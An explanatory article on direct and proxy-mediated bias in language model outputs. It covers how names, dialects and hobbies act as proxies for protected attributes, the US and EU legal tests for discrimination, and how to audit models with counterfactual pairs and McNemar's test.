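# Direct and proxy-mediated bias in language model outputs

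## What direct and proxy-mediated bias mean

Employers now use large language models, which learn from huge collections of text to predict the next word, to screen résumés and draft assessments. Researchers have also tested them on decisions about loans, visas and tenancies. In all these uses, a model may treat two people differently even though they don't differ in any relevant way. The bias is direct when the difference in treatment results from a word that names a person's sex, race or religion. It is proxy-mediated when the text never names the trait and the difference results from something more common in one group than in another, such as a first name, a dialect or a hobby. Deleting the word "female" from every job application therefore removes one source of unequal treatment, but the model can still treat applicants differently because of their names, dialects or hobbies.

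Suppose a woman and a man apply for the same job with the same work history, education and skills. The woman's application comes in three versions. Version A states that she is female. Version B omits her sex but gives her first name, Anna. Version C omits both but lists a women's rugby team under "activities". The man's application has three matching versions, which use "male", the name Peter and a men's rugby team.

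Sex is the *protected attribute* here. Protected attributes are characteristics, such as sex, race, religion and age, for which unequal treatment is restricted by law or widely considered wrong. The legal lists vary by country. A *cue* is any part of the input that states the attribute or lets a reader guess it. The word "female", the name Anna and the rugby team are all cues. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) uses four kinds of cue: first names, dialect, earlier conversations with the model, and stated labels. The labels and names appear in a stored memory line ("User is a Black male"), so a cue need not be in what the user has just typed.

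A *proxy* is a cue that is correlated with the attribute but does not state it. The name Anna is a proxy for being a woman. The women's rugby team is also a proxy, because "women's" describes the team and a male physiotherapist could list the same one. It is a borderline case, since the word does appear in the text.

*Direct bias* is a difference in output caused by a cue that states the protected attribute, such as when the model proposes a lower salary for version A than for the same text with "male" in it. *Proxy-mediated bias* is an unfair difference in output that arises because the model responds to a proxy. The second definition includes "unfair" because a proxy can also carry information relevant to the job, which the word "female" almost never does. For a post as a rugby coach, the team is relevant experience, and a higher score for it may be reasonable. Showing proxy-mediated bias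 therefore requires showing both that the model responds to the proxy and that the resulting difference is unfair.

*ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) gives a close parallel from religion. In its example, Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, a small open model, received a loaded question about a person identified by the label "Muslim", by the name Mohammed, or by the habit of praying five times a day. The model declined to answer when given the label or the name, but gave the stereotyped answer when given the prayer habit. This is a single example, but an auditor who tested only the label would have missed the stereotyped answer.

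"Direct" bias is bias through a cue that states the attribute, since a language model receives text and never meets the applicant. If a clerk typed "female" on a man's application by mistake, the model would process it as it processes a woman's. Names can mislead a model in the same way. Vedula and colleagues point out that Jean is a woman's name in English and a man's in French, so a Frenchman named Jean may receive whatever penalty or advantage the model gives women. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) wrote twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, and they state that they assigned each version's racial group through cues. When asked to name the group, four models almost always recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but recognised the White ones only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they could not tell.

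### How the associations get into a model

A language model can learn a prejudice from its training text without anyone deliberately adding it. During pretraining, the main phase of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word of a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar representations. If "she" appears near "nurse" more often than near "carpenter" in the training text, a model that predicts well must reproduce that pattern. First names such as Anna become part of the pattern because they appear near "she" and "her". Dialects and places become part of it through the occupations and judgements that writers mention alongside them. The model can then associate a name with an occupation, or with an opinion about competence, without needing the word "woman".

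*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier, much simpler programs, which represent a word by the words around it, learn associations from ordinary text alone that resemble those psychologists measure in people. In *A Study of Implicit Ranking Unfairness in Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that a language model's internal vectors for certain user names lie closer to the words for a particular gender or group.

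In *How Far Can Bias Go?* (2024), Thaler, Köksal and colleagues counted the associations in the training text itself, which they could do because the developers of the OLMo models publish all of it in a collection named Dolma. They sampled 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and counted the gendered words in sentences that mention the occupation. Only 28 of the 220 appeared more often with female words than with male ones. They then had the model continue neutral openings about a worker's typical day and counted the gendered words in its output. On a scale where zero means an even split between the sexes, the training text scored 0.25 and the model's output 0.35, so the model reproduced the imbalance and somewhat exaggerated it. This is about as close a look at the transfer as anyone has managed, but it is a correlation within one family of models. Nobody retrained OLMo on altered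 text, which would be the causal test.

The evidence is thinner for dialect. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) suggest that web pages parodying African American English, the dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans, are one way contempt for its speakers gets into the training data. They did not measure this.

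After pretraining, developers train the model further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its outputs. This later training mostly corrects what a model says openly about groups. Hofmann and colleagues suggest this is because people recognise an open insult and filter it out or rate it down, while the usual rating data contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the same content alike in two dialects. They compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which had been trained on human feedback. When asked openly about African Americans, GPT-3 produced adjectives with an average favourability of 0.22 on a scale from −2 to 2, and GPT-3.5 produced adjectives averaging 1.05. For people who merely wrote in African American English, the averages were −1.15 and −1.03, which is not a significant change. Both models are long out of date, and they differ in more than the feedback.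 *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) is a cleaner test because it followed two small Llama 3.2 models through the later training. Openly expressed bias fell, in the larger model almost to zero, while bias on an indirect measure stayed the same.

Training after pretraining also changes what a model assumes when the prompt leaves something unstated. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) prompted OLMo 3 at four successive training stages to write stories about workers whose sex was not given. Compared with the pretrained model, the odds that the worker would be a woman were 2.3 times as high after the first stage of later training and 3.1 times as high after the last. Women appeared more often in nearly every occupation, but the ranking of occupations persisted and carpenters were still portrayed as men. Compared with an artist,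 a secretary had about eight times the odds of being a woman, and a carpenter had less than a hundredth of the odds.

Naming a group does not always make a model more careful. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) separates naming a person's dialect from showing a passage written in it, much as version A differs from the other two. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) report in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* that the associations in the German study were stronger when the prompt named the dialect, and they found the same with Straattaal, a Dutch urban youth variety.

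### Intent, tone and the unconscious

"Direct" and "proxy-mediated" describe the route from a cue to an output, and bias by either route can be deliberate or unintended. An employer who wants to hire no women, but doesn't want to put that in writing, could instruct a model to mark down anyone with a women's sports team on their résumé. That bias would be intended and would run entirely through a proxy. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) recounts that Amazon dropped its résumé screener after discovering that it put women at a disadvantage, which suggests that the bias was unintended. Changing a model's input will not show what anyone intended.

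Tone is also a poor guide to either kind of bias. In tests by Hofmann and colleagues, GPT-4 used only flattering adjectives, such as "brilliant", when asked about African Americans, but it still matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. A search for slurs would have missed this bias. Direct bias can also occur in polite text. For example, a warm letter about a "dedicated female candidate" may end with a lower salary than the same letter about a man.

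The third confusion comes from psychology. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey, traces the term "implicit bias" to Greenwald's 1995 work on attitudes that operate outside a person's control. Psychologists measure these attitudes with the Implicit Association Test, which compares how fast people sort words when stereotyped categories share a key and when they don't. A model has no comparable reaction times, and nobody has shown that it has attitudes it is unaware of alongside those it avows. Oldenhof and colleagues conclude that for models, "implicit" and "explicit" describe how the researcher asks. They also gave forty Dutch speakers a version of the word-association task that researchers use on models. In 100 of 160 completed tests, every answer followed the stereotype, which looks more like a strategy than a reflex. If the task does not capture automatic reactions in people, it is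 weak evidence that models have them.

Papers on models also use "implicit" in two ways that an auditor has to distinguish. It can mean that the *cue* is indirect, such as a person praying five times a day, or that the *task* is indirect while the cue is explicit. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, asked Llama 3 70B either to rate its agreement with a stereotype about "black" and "white" or to pair those two words with items such as a wallet and a revolver. Later training cut agreement with the stereotypes from about 50% to 8% but raised the share of stereotyped pairings from 64% to 91%. These prompts contained no proxies, so the result doesn't show that proxies escape correction. When the researchers used proxies instead, in the form of names such as DeShawn and Jake, the trained model's share of stereotyped pairings dropped to 38.5%, below the 50% expected by chance.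 They attribute this to the trained model processing the bare words as colours and the names as references to race.

### Pairs and averages

An auditor can change one cue in a record and keep the rest the same, or can collect real texts from two groups and compare the model's outputs. Two inputs that are identical except for one cue form a *counterfactual pair*. Version A with "female" and the same text with "male" are one example. If the outputs differ consistently across many such pairs, the difference can only come from that word.

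A difference between group averages can combine direct bias, proxy-mediated bias and real differences between applicants. Suppose a model scores a pool of real applications, and the men average 74 points and the women 70. An auditor changes the stated sex on the women's applications to male, leaves everything else alone, and their average rises to 71. One point of the gap came from the stated sex and three from the rest of the text. Those three points may still include bias, because the rest of the text contains hobbies and turns of phrase that act as proxies, along with any real differences in experience. A model can also be biased when the averages are equal. If the women in the pool have stronger records and the model marks each of them down, the two groups may have the same average.

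Hofmann and colleagues ran their dialect tests on two sets of tweets. The first had 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into standard English. The second had 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect. The translated pairs isolate grammar and vocabulary. The unrelated tweets are closer to what a screening system would process, because people who write in different dialects also tend to write about different things, and a comparison that removes these differences in topic can understate the harm. The two sets gave broadly similar results.

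Paired comparisons also have weaknesses. The male and female résumés that Keita and colleagues compared differ in name, title, pronouns and descriptive wording, so the basic gap combines the effects of all four. They needed a further experiment with identical wording to separate the effect of wording from the rest. A single pair also provides almost no evidence, since a model can answer the same request differently each time. With GPT-4o-mini as the recruiter, the male version earned an estimated $899 more on average, but either version could earn more for an individual résumé. An average over pairs can also mislead. If a cue raises half the scores and lowers the other half by the same amount, the average difference is zero even though the model is reacting to something irrelevant.

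### Which outputs can be biased

The simplest output is a decision. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues wrote 70 yes-or-no questions, such as whether to grant a loan, and filled each with stated attributes or with a name that suggests race and gender. They recorded both the model's answer and the probability it gave to "yes". A fall in that probability from 0.9 to 0.7 doesn't change the answer, but a fall of the same size would in a closer case.

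A score can register small differences, and these can have large consequences. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) had models rate anonymised résumés from 1 to 100. The résumés differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. They shortlisted only the résumés with the highest score for the job, so a candidate who falls one point short of that score because of a hobby is excluded.

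Free text can differ between groups in what it praises and how varied it is. Gadhia and colleagues measured, among other things, how favourably a story portrays its subject and how similar stories about the same sex are to each other. In a ranked list, the output is the order, which matters because people look mainly at the top. Xu and colleagues call a ranking fair if the distribution of lists stays the same when the user's sensitive attribute changes but their browsing history does not.

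The same cues can affect these outputs by different amounts. In the résumé experiment by Keita and colleagues, every model tested gave the male version a higher average salary estimate, while the lists of recommended jobs leaned only slightly towards management. An audit of the job lists alone would have missed most of the difference.

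## Deciding which cues count as direct and which as proxies

An auditor who tests a résumé screener has to list the cues in the résumés and decide which state a protected attribute directly and which are proxies for one. Some are easy to classify, such as "female", which states a sex, or a postcode, which does not state a race. Others, such as a pregnancy or membership of the women's rugby team, could count as either, and lawyers and computer scientists classify them by different tests. The classification determines which experiment the auditor runs and what the results can show. In Europe, it can also determine whether the employer may offer a justification at all.

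### Capacity and use

"Proxy" can describe a correlation in the world, such as the one between postcode and race, or a model's behavior, as when a credit model uses postcode as a proxy for race. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) surveys earlier definitions and calls the first *proxy capacity* and the second *proxy use*. Capacity is how well someone could recover the attribute from the cue, and use is how far the cue changes the model's output. In Tschantz's view, a cue must have capacity to be a proxy, and proxy discrimination generally requires use as well.

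Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, built a legal test on the same pair, capacity and use. A modern program could probably predict skin colour from a set of face photographs, but a system trained on them doesn't necessarily use skin colour to anyone's disadvantage. A system can also use a feature that has no capacity to predict group membership. A screener that marks down résumés in a certain typeface is behaving arbitrarily, but the typeface is not a proxy for any group if all groups choose it equally often.

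Capacity is a matter of degree and depends on the population. Tschantz imagines a feature that has no correlation with the attribute worldwide, a strong one in the United States, none in the state of Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta. If a company sells its hiring program everywhere but most of the users are in Atlanta, whether the feature is a proxy depends on which population the auditor picks. The sensible choice is usually the people the program will judge.

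How much a cue reveals also depends on the rest of the text. The language someone speaks at home is much stronger evidence of whether they are an immigrant when the country they live in is known. Weerts and colleagues describe a school that admitted only boys until a certain year. The school's name alone reveals little about a graduate's sex, but the name together with an early enough graduation date shows that the graduate is male. Résumés contain many such combinations, and a language model processes all the parts together. An auditor who checks cues one at a time will miss these combinations.

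Nearly every feature has some capacity, so an auditor could accuse almost any of them of being a proxy, which Tschantz calls "proxy fishing". He suggests starting with the features that have the most capacity or that show other warning signs, such as decisions that end up correlated with the attribute, or a model that uses the feature because of what it reveals about the attribute. He concludes that no combination of these conditions is clearly necessary and sufficient, so capacity and use are best treated as minimum requirements.

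Use has a narrow and a wide meaning. Weerts and colleagues describe a screener for software jobs that reads an applicant's degree subject and years of programming experience. It gives great weight to experience and almost none to the subject. But people who study software engineering start programming earlier, so a different subject would have led to different experience and a different score. Write Ŷ for the model's output, P for the cue and X′ for everything else in the input, and let do(…) mean that someone sets a value instead of merely observing it. The narrow test holds the rest of the input fixed and looks for a difference:

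Pr(Ŷ = y | do(P = p, X′ = x′)) ≠ Pr(Ŷ = y | do(P = p′, X′ = x′))

The wide test lets the rest of the input change in response to the cue:

Pr(Ŷ = y | do(P = p)) ≠ Pr(Ŷ = y | do(P = p′))

A counterfactual pair is a narrow test, and it barely detects the influence of the degree subject. The wide test detects it clearly, but requires a theory of how the rest of the résumé would have turned out, and auditors seldom have one they can defend.

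### Two causal definitions

Correlation is a loose standard, so some researchers have asked for a causal link. Kilbertus and colleagues (2017) use causal graphs, diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effects. As Tschantz reports, they define a proxy as any descendant of the attribute that the analyst chooses to label as one. A descendant is anything that can be reached from the attribute by following the arrows. The name Anna can be labeled a proxy for sex, because parents choose names with the child's sex in mind.

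Tschantz objects that the definition excludes cases most people would include. Suppose an employer wants to avoid workers with expensive healthcare and asks applicants whether they are willing to gather shopping carts, a reported practice at Walmart. Willingness to push carts doesn't cause low medical bills, and low bills don't cause the willingness. Good health causes both. By the causal definition the question is no proxy for healthcare costs, although that is exactly how the employer uses it. The phrase "chooses to label" also leaves the moral decision with the analyst, who has to say which effects of sex or race a model may respond to. (Path-specific effects are a formal way of recording that decision.)

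Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, start from the outcome the decision-maker wants to predict. They define proxy discrimination as a neutral-looking practice that is useful to the decision-maker at least partly *because* it disadvantages a protected group. Their example is a life insurer whose program charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which raise the risk of certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to carry the variants. It should stop predicting claims once the insurer controls for genetic risk, so it is a proxy for that risk. Controlling for race would not weaken this prediction, so Prince and Schwarcz would not call the practice proxy discrimination by race, even though Black customers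 may still pay more.

Weerts and colleagues illustrate the difference with two graphs. In the first, arrows run from the mutation that causes Huntington's disease to a person's later health and to membership of a patient support group. No arrow connects the group to health. An insurer who is barred from using genetic tests can still predict illness from membership, but only because the mutation causes both. Prince and Schwarcz would call this proxy discrimination, and membership can also be a proxy under the definition of Kilbertus and colleagues, since it descends from the mutation.

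In the second graph, arrows run from education to an applicant's vocabulary, qualifications and religious belief, on the assumption that more schooling tends to weaken belief. A hiring program that rewards the vocabulary associated with more education will then disadvantage religious applicants. But vocabulary predicts qualifications because both depend on education, and it would still do so among people of the same faith. Prince and Schwarcz would therefore not count this as proxy discrimination, though it may still be unlawful on other grounds. The other causal definition also excludes it, because vocabulary isn't a descendant of religion.

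The two definitions differ when the attribute has no bearing on the real outcome. Suppose women and men do a job equally well and a language model scores Anna below Peter. The name is a causal descendant of sex and changing it changes the score, so the case meets Kilbertus and colleagues' definition. Prince and Schwarcz's definition does not clearly cover it, because nobody intended the difference and the name can't have helped predict performance when sex doesn't predict it. Their definition fits a program trained on a known outcome, such as insurance claims. A general language model is trained to predict text, and it may carry an association from that text into a task where the association has no predictive value. An auditor of such a model often has no outcome data with which to check usefulness, but can measure capacity and use from inputs and outputs, which is a good practical reason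 to prefer the two-part account.

Prince and Schwarcz's approach still helps explain why a program relies on a proxy. They imagine a job that requires tall workers and a program with no data on height. Sex would help predict height, but the law forbids using sex, so the program relies on Netflix viewing habits that reveal it. If the employer supplies the applicants' heights, the viewing habits no longer improve the program's predictions. The Huntington's case has no such remedy, because no permitted fact predicts the disease as well as the mutation does. A program without data on the mutation will use whatever other data correlates with it.

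### How the law sorts cues

US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone less favourably because of a protected trait, and it requires either intent or a rule that explicitly classifies people by the trait. Intentional discrimination through a proxy also counts, as in redlining, where American lenders and insurers used geography to exclude people by race by refusing to serve Black neighbourhoods. *Disparate impact* doesn't require intent. A claimant shows that a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group, often by comparing selection rates, as in the four-fifths rule. The employer can defend the practice as a business necessity, but the claimant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would achieve the same end. Prince and Schwarcz classify unintended proxy discrimination as disparate impact,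 and say that such claims are available in employment and housing but generally not under state insurance law.

The prevailing legal view is that a program has no intentions of its own. Prince and Schwarcz assume that its discrimination becomes intentional only if a person builds it in, or knows about it and keeps using the program. If so, an audit can change an employer's legal position, because an employer who has read the results can no longer claim not to know about the discrimination. The legal scholars Grimmelmann and Westreich, whom Tschantz quotes, worry that a rule based on knowledge alone would discourage employers from examining their models.

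European Union law draws the line elsewhere. *Direct discrimination* is less favourable treatment "on grounds of" a protected characteristic. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues point out in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) that it requires no intent or moral wrongdoing, so it reaches further than disparate treatment. It also covers some criteria that don't mention the characteristic. In *Dekker* (1990), the EU's Court of Justice held that a decision based on pregnancy is direct discrimination by sex, because the two are inseparable. In *Kalliri*, the court considered a minimum height of 1.70 metres for police applicants, which excludes most women but also short men. It treated the requirement as *indirect discrimination*, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage.

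Some proxy bias legally counts as direct discrimination, but the courts have not made clear when it does. British judges, whose law developed alongside the EU's, ask whether everyone harmed by a criterion has the protected characteristic. In *James v Eastleigh* (1990), a swimming pool let people in free once they reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Everyone who had to pay because of that difference was a man between 60 and 64, so the policy was direct discrimination even though it didn't affect most men.

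The Court of Justice is less strict. In *WABE* (2021), it held that a workplace ban on all visible signs of belief was not direct discrimination, since anyone may hold a belief. A ban on large, conspicuous signs could be direct discrimination, because some religions require a head covering. Such a ban would not be direct discrimination under the British test, because it would also apply to an atheist wearing a large political badge. Weerts and colleagues infer from the cases that the link between the criterion and the characteristic must be more than statistical, in that the person would not have met the criterion *but for* the characteristic. They acknowledge that no court has said this explicitly.

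A close link to a protected characteristic is not enough. Weerts and colleagues read the cases as also requiring that the criterion significantly influenced the outcome, though it need not be the main cause. They cite a British case in which an employee lost her job after her relationship with a manager ended. She argued that this would not have happened if she had been a man. The tribunal found that she lost her job because the relationship broke down, and that her sex was only part of the background.

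In EU law, the defences available to an employer depend on whether the discrimination is direct or indirect. An employer can justify indirect discrimination by showing a legitimate aim and means that are appropriate and necessary, but direct discrimination is allowed only under a few specific exceptions. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the court refused to let insurers set premiums by sex, although sex helps to predict claims. So if an audit in the EU shows that a screener marks down applicants for being pregnant, the employer can't defend this by arguing that pregnancy predicts absence. If the screener marks down applicants from a particular postcode, the employer can try to justify this by pointing to commuting times.

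In the United States, the argument would mostly be about business necessity. Several scholars whom Tschantz quotes expect employers to win it easily, because a program trained to predict job performance is job-related almost by definition. But Grimmelmann and Westreich would require an employer to show that the scores *explain* performance and do not merely correlate with it. An employer who uses a general language model without further training has a weaker case than these scholars had in mind, since nobody trained the model on that employer's staff. Evidence of validity is scarce even for specialised tools. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation of 18 companies that sell algorithmic hiring assessments, only one of which had published validation studies.

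The federal government has largely withdrawn from disparate-impact enforcement. President Trump's Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, told agencies to give such cases low priority and told the attorney general to start repealing the disparate-impact rules for federally funded programmes. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then gave its staff until the end of September 2025 to close pending charges based only on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules on federal funding.

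Congress wrote the disparate-impact test for employment into law in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue. They can challenge a single step of the selection process, such as the screener, whereas the commission's earlier policy was generally to act only if the whole process produced unequal results. For a US employer, evidence of proxy-mediated bias now matters mostly in private lawsuits and under state law.

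### Sorting the hard cases

Legal tests differ by country and remain unsettled, so auditors do best to sort cues by what the words mean and note the likely legal category separately. A cue is direct if its meaning includes the attribute; otherwise it is at most a proxy.

Under this rule, *pregnancy* is a proxy because it reveals sex almost perfectly without meaning "woman". The inference works in only one direction, since most women are not pregnant at any given time. Tschantz describes a stricter definition by Datta and colleagues, which pregnancy would fail because it requires the proxy and the attribute to predict each other. EU law nonetheless treats a decision based on pregnancy as direct discrimination. US law is similar, since in 1978 Congress defined sex discrimination in employment to include pregnancy. The auditor's report should therefore list pregnancy under proxies, with a prominent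 legal warning.

The same warning may apply to paternity leave. Fagan's *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* gives it as an example of a variable that correlates closely with sex. But nearly everyone who takes paternity leave is a man who would not have taken it but for his sex, so an EU court might well treat the link as more than a correlation.

"Mrs." is a direct cue because it means a married woman. Weerts and colleagues found nearly direct cues in the Adult dataset, a set of 1994 US census records often used to test fairness methods. Its column for each person's relationship to the householder lists 19,715 men and one woman as husbands, and 2,328 women and three men as wives. Yet the column as a whole scored only 0.271 for association with sex, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (the two columns are interchangeable), because categories such as "not in family"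 contain many men and many women. An auditor who looked only at that score could miss that "husband" and "wife" almost always identify a person's sex. "Mrs." also indicates marital status, which "Mr." does not, so replacing one with the other changes two things at once. "Ms." and "Mr." make a cleaner pair.

A *historically Black college* is an American institution founded to educate Black students when many others refused them. The phrase names a race, but it describes the college rather than the person who attended, just as "women's" in "women's rugby team" describes the team. The college's own name, such as Howard University, usually doesn't mention race at all. Both are proxies, and they are worth testing separately because a model may respond to the word "Black" and ignore the name, or the other way round. Attending one of these colleges is informative about a person's race, although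 they admit students of every race. Most Black graduates went elsewhere, so the absence of the cue reveals little. Fagan gives a similar example, a lender's program that turns down applicants who attended a particular high school. Testing this kind of proxy is difficult because a degree is also a qualification. A fair comparison needs a second college of similar standing, and people may disagree about which one that is.

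A postcode is the standard example of a proxy. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, in the California Law Review, notes that scholars and advocates also apply the term to income and prior arrests because they correlate strongly with race, but that the definition of a racial proxy remains "far from obvious". How well a postcode predicts race depends on how segregated the area is, so a result from Chicago may not hold in a mixed small town. Under EU law, a postcode is unlikely to count as inseparable from ethnicity. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), the Court of Justice refused to presume even that people born in the same country share an ethnic origin. All 23 people from Laos in the Adult dataset are recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, but Weerts and colleagues doubt that a court would accept the country as an inseparable proxy. The sample is tiny, and it is hard to argue that these people would have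 come from another country if their race had been different.

Whether dialect counts as a proxy under the causal definition depends on what race is taken to be. Children learn to speak from the people around them. If race means ancestry or appearance, African American English correlates with it through upbringing, and whether the dialect causally descends from race is debatable. If race means a social position, which includes the community someone grows up in, the dialect clearly descends from it. Weerts and colleagues report a long-running dispute over whether race can be treated as a single variable that can be switched in a causal graph. Under the two-part account, dialect can be classified as a proxy and tested without settling that dispute, because it reveals race to some degree and the matched tweets that Hofmann and colleagues used changed the models' outputs without mentioning race.

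*Years of experience* is a strong proxy for age, but a screener should still use it. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), which Prince and Schwarcz discuss, a company had fired an employee shortly before he became entitled to his pension. The US Supreme Court held that years of service are distinct from age, even though the two are obviously correlated. It added that the case would be different if the company had targeted employees by pension status on the assumption that they were older. Using experience is therefore usually acceptable, even though it can stand in for age. A rule against applicants with *more* than ten years' experience deserves much closer scrutiny, since extra experience rarely makes someone worse at a job.

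### Why studies disagree about names

First names are proxies by the same rule. Researchers use them more than any other cue but disagree about what kind of cue they are.

Castleman and colleagues treat names as an implicit signal, and awards and organisations that mention a group as explicit signals. The explicit signals follow templates, such as an award from a "National Association of" professionals from that group. They gave nine models pairs of equally qualified résumés, 2,224 pairs for each kind of signal. The models could decline to choose, which was the right answer. With names, the models wrongly preferred a candidate at nearly the same rate for every group, between 10% and 12%, so a test using names alone would have found almost no difference between the groups. With awards and organisations, the rate was 14% for White men and between 22% and 25% for Black men, Black women and White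 women.

The study shows that the kind of cue matters, but it doesn't isolate direct bias, because an award conveys more than race. A model may treat an award as a sign of merit even if it is irrelevant to the job. An association for White professionals would also suggest a political outlook that an association for Black professionals does not, and a model could rate a candidate lower for that. To measure direct bias, an auditor needs a cue that states only "White" or "Black".

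Vedula and colleagues treat names as both proxies and explicit cues. They criticise names as poor proxies, partly because a name such as Sameer suggests a Hindu in some communities and a Muslim in others. But they took their explicit questions from existing question sets that identify some of the people by name, and they conclude that models suppress stereotypes when identity is explicit, "whether by a direct label or by name". On questions that gave too little information to answer, eight open models correctly answered that the information was insufficient 87% of the time in the explicit condition, but only 27% of the time when the text instead described characteristics such as praying five times a day.

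The gap is large, and a handful of names is unlikely to explain it. But because the study groups some names with labels, the gap can't show whether models treat names more like labels or more like characteristics. The gap between labels alone and characteristics would be wider than the published one if names produced more stereotyped answers than labels did, and narrower if they produced fewer. Some of the characteristics also come closer than any name to stating that a person belongs to a group. Saying that someone "is homeless", one of the study's cues for poverty, is close to saying that they are poor. Muslim prayer is so closely tied to the religion that a court following *WABE* might find the two inseparable. A European lawyer could therefore call one of this study's implicit cues direct, while treating the name Mohammed as only correlated with religion.

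Xu and colleagues, who study the rankings that models produce for individual users, class user names as *non-sensitive* information. Their results suggest that a company that deletes the gender field but keeps the names has not made its rankings neutral. The classification can lead to this mistake, because a developer who removes only "sensitive" fields will leave the names in. Any remaining difference between groups could then come from the names, from browsing histories or from both.

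Suppose a new model treats Anna and Peter identically. It has passed a test for implicit bias under Castleman and colleagues' classification, but a test for explicit bias under the one Vedula and colleagues use for their explicit questions. Under the second classification, the result doesn't show how the model responds to subtler cues. The experiment is the same, so a reader who compares figures for "implicit bias" across studies may be comparing different things. Auditors can avoid this by reporting results for stated labels, names and other proxies separately and printing the exact words they used for each.

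## Testing for direct bias by changing a stated attribute

The test for direct bias uses counterfactual pairs that differ only in the words that state the attribute. Researchers have long tested employers this way by sending them matching applications. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) proposed the same kind of experiment for auditing models. Small mistakes in the design or the statistics can hide a real bias or suggest one that doesn't exist.

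### Building the pairs

The auditor first chooses a decision that someone intends to give the model, such as whether to interview an applicant. The attribute has to be irrelevant to the right answer. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) lists several kinds of question where the attribute is relevant, including those about health risks. For example, a woman and a man who ask about their risk of breast cancer should get different answers. It also helps to phrase every question so that "yes" is good for the person, as Tamkin and colleagues did. Otherwise, a model that favoured women would say yes to their loans more often and to their evictions less often, and the two effects could cancel out.

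The next step is to write templates, which are case descriptions with a gap for the attribute. In *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for fairness tests, a reviewer reads each request with the gap empty and confirms that a well-behaved model would answer it. Templates based on real records are better than invented ones. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) took 572 real CVs without names and added one line at the top of each, such as "Gender: Female".

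Both versions need a label, because adding any line can change the output. Ul Haq and colleagues tested Laya, a small open model that gives the same CV the same scores every time. Adding "Gender: Female" moved candidates down by an average of 1.15 places in pools of 41 to 65, and adding "Gender: Male" moved them down by 1.26. If the female label had been compared only with an unlabelled CV, the result would have looked like bias against women.

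The two versions of a text differ only in the stated attribute, although in many texts the pronouns have to change too. In *Qistas*, the versions are identical to the byte except for that one value. The auditor should remove names and other cues that could contradict the label, since a CV with "male" above the name Anna mostly tests how the model handles contradictions. The model's settings should also match. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) used the same seed for both versions wherever the provider allowed it. A seed is a number that fixes the model's random choices.

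Finally, the auditor repeats the test with several wordings and several samples of each. Even current models can score the same text differently from one run to the next. Ul Haq and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol score the same CVs seven times. In a typical run, 30% of Luna's usual top five candidates dropped out of the top five, as did 18% of Sol's.

### Analysing the pairs

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 applications and asks a model whether to interview each applicant, once with "male" in the text and once with "female". The model says yes to 620 of the male versions and 590 of the female versions.

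| | Female version: yes | Female version: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Male version: yes** | 570 | 50 |
| **Male version: no** | 20 | 360 |

In 930 pairs the label made no difference to the answer. The evidence about direction comes from the other 70. If the label had no systematic effect, these should split about evenly, but 50 favour the man and 20 favour the woman. McNemar's test measures how surprising that split is:

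(50 − 20)² / (50 + 20) = 900 / 70 ≈ 12.9

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 in 5% of tests, and a value of 12.9 or higher in about 1 in 3,000. The difference is 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.4 to 4.6.

An auditor who ignored the pairing would compare 620 out of 1,000 with 590 out of 1,000 as if they came from unrelated groups. The standard test for two proportions gives a z of about 1.4, short of the 1.96 needed for significance, so the auditor would report no detectable bias. Two unrelated groups could easily differ by 30 yes answers because one happened to include stronger applicants, but this can't happen in the paired data because every applicant is in both groups.

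In Gaebler and colleagues' hiring audit, the usual comparison of selection rates between groups was too imprecise to support a firm conclusion, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine. When the researchers changed only the names and pronouns on the same applications, they found slightly higher ratings for women and racial minorities across 11 models.

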